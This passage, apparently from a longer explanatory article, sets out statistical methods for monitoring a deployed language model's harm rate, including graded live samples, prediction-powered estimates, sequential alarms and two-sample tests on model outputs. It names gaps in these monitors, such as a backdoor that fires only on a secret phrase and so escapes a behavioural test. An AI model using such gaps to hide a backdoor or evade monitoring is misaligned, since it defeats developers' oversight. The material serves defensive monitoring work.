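| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Within a single type of shift, performance tended to worsen as distance grew. The longer the gap between the training and test periods, the larger the shift and the more often the first copy lost. This relationship did not hold across types. User groups, defined by when people first used the service and how often, differed less than time periods did, yet the first copy lost twice as often across user groups. It lost almost as often across user groups as across places, although the places differed far more.

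The study design may explain some of this. In the time comparisons, the second copy trained on all months up to the test month, so much of its training data came from the same months as the first copy's, while the user groups and places did not overlap. The lopsided results are also surprising for two copies of one base model with equal amounts of training. Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity of random samples but report no win rates for copies trained on such samples. Those win rates would show how much of the gap comes from the shift.

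Their headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not the size of the drop in quality. A copy that gave slightly worse answers every time would lose every comparison. GPT-4o judged helpfulness, accuracy and detail, not safety. Most importantly for the developer, the experiment measured what a small model gains from training on the right group's prompts, while she wants to know how one fixed model's harm rate differs between two sets of prompts, as in the comparison by Williams and colleagues.

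### Grading live responses

The developer can measure the harm rate in current traffic directly by grading a random sample of responses from live use. This accounts for prompt drift, model updates and changes in tools or settings together, and it needs no encoder. But it requires access to the responses, permission to read them and a trustworthy way to grade them.

It also supports conclusions that a non-rejection does not. If 3,000 independent random responses contain no unsafe ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 0.1%. Rare harms require more grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate of 13.7 per 100,000 had doubled, she would need about 66,000 graded responses, even if she knew the old rate exactly.

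A language model can grade that many, but its mistakes matter when harm is rare. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, the false flags would outnumber real cases at that rate by about seven to one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct such a grader with a small number of trusted grades. Their estimate of the risk is

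$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar a_{\text{large}} + \big(\bar t_{\text{small}} - \eta\,\bar a_{\text{small}}\big),$$

where ā is the average automatic grade, t̄ is the average trusted grade, and "large" and "small" are the two samples. The number η sets how much weight the automatic grades get. On average the automatic terms cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the automatic grader is.

Suppose the automatic grader flags 0.4% of 100,000 responses. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags five, and people confirm two of those and find no others. With η = 1, the estimated harm rate is 0.4% + 0.2% − 0.5%, or 0.1%. Its standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, larger than the 0.14 points from the 1,000 human grades alone, because the false flags add noise. An η of about 0.4 would reduce it to 0.11 points. Zhang and colleagues choose η from earlier data for this reason.

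One test of the method used a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one trusted and 15 automatic grades at each step. After harder questions were introduced, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for trusted grades alone. The alarm came earlier with a better automatic grader, on average at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Wrong answers to hard questions are much more common than unsafe responses usually are, so a harm monitor would probably need far more grades.

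### Testing for a harmful rise

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn graded responses into an alarm that ignores benign shifts. Their null hypothesis is

$$R_Q \le R_P + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the largest rise that the developer will accept. She computes an upper confidence limit on the old harm rate, then updates a lower confidence limit on the new one as grades arrive. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than ε. The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so, as with the betting tests, checking it continually does not inflate the false alarm rate.

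The old evaluation limits how sensitive this alarm can be. If one of the developer's 1,000 evaluation responses was unsafe, the measured harm rate is 0.1%, but the exact 97.5% upper confidence limit is 0.56%. Even with ε = 0 and unlimited current grades, she could not count on an alarm until the true rate exceeded 0.56%, more than five times the measured rate. Grading more of the old responses would help, if she still has them.

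When traffic keeps changing, the test tracks the average harm rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late rise. If the rate is 0.1% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 1%, the running average takes more than six weeks to reach 0.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step as a remedy. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses another method for the same problem and shows that its expected delay is shorter when the risk has risen more.

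If the alarm does not go off, that does not prove the harm rate is acceptable, just as failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it true. To show that the rate is acceptable, the developer would need an upper limit on the current rate, like the one calculated from 3,000 safe responses.

### Two-sample tests on outputs

If the developer suspects the model has changed, she can hold the prompts fixed and apply a two-sample test to its replies. *Model Equality Testing* uses an MMD whose kernel compares only replies to the same prompt, counting the positions where the two texts match. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing a model's weights or adding a watermark to its text. When applied to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, it flagged 11 as different from the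 versions Meta had released.

The test compares fresh replies with the original model's replies to the same prompts, which can be saved at the time of the evaluation or generated later from a copy of the model. It does not need grades, so a rejection shows only that the text has changed. For instance, fine-tuning a model on code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia passages, but such a change need not affect safety. Because the prompts are fixed, the test also cannot detect drift in traffic.

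The test misses some model changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that its power stayed below 20% when a provider replaced smaller models with compressed versions, and that differences in the software that runs a model could cause false results. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that ranks the service's reply among about 100 replies from a local copy of the model, but this requires the local model's probability for each token.

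Richter and colleagues compare scores for a behaviour, such as toxicity, instead of raw text. They give each prompt to the old and new models, and a scoring function rates both replies from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from earlier scores to tell the two models apart and bets on the next pair. The test divides each round's winnings by e<sup>ε</sup>, so the bettor's wealth tends to grow only if the score distributions differ by more than the tolerance ε.

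This largely removes the problem of the unknown norm. If the score is the probability of harm, the difference in average scores is the difference in harm rates on those prompts, so there is no need to guess how harm varies across an embedding space. Richter and colleagues set one tolerance at the distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on other tasks, such as classification or turning code into text. One of these was more toxic than a version deliberately made less likely to refuse requests.

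The test needs access to both models and a reliable score for the behaviour being tested. Some behaviours, such as deception, do not yet have such a score. Richter and colleagues also say that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only after a secret phrase. If the test prompts do not contain the phrase, the two models' scores will match.

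| Method | What it needs besides prompts | Responds to prompt drift | Responds to model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on prompts | An encoder | Yes, harmful or not | No |
| Grading live responses | Responses and grades | If the harm rate changes | If the harm rate changes |
| Harmful-shift test | Grades from both periods and a tolerance | If the harm rate rises enough | If the harm rate rises enough |
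| *Model Equality Testing* | Old and new replies to fixed prompts | No | Yes, harmful or not |
| Behavioural-shift test | Both models, a score and a tolerance | No | If the scores change enough |

### Using an input test to direct grading

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitors should test separately for changes in data and for a loss of performance. An input test assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, which the paper says typically can't be verified without explicit testing. The paper covers predictive models in medicine and excludes language models, but the same reasoning applies to them.

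In their proposed workflow, a significant change in the data triggers the performance test. One of the data tests uses labels, so a change in the relation can also trigger it. If the developer relied only on her prompt test as the trigger, she would start grading only after the prompts had changed and would miss problems like the calculator-hacking error. It would be safer to grade a random sample every week and use the prompt test to decide where to grade more.

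Suppose the test rejects, and the prompts with the most extreme witness values are in Spanish. The developer counts this week's Spanish prompts, finds that they make up 5% of traffic, and grades 500 responses drawn at random from that group. Because she has oversampled the group, she weights its harm rate by its 5% share of traffic. If 10 of the 500 responses are unsafe, Spanish prompts contribute 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1 percentage points, to the overall harm rate, which equals the entire rate she measured in the original evaluation.
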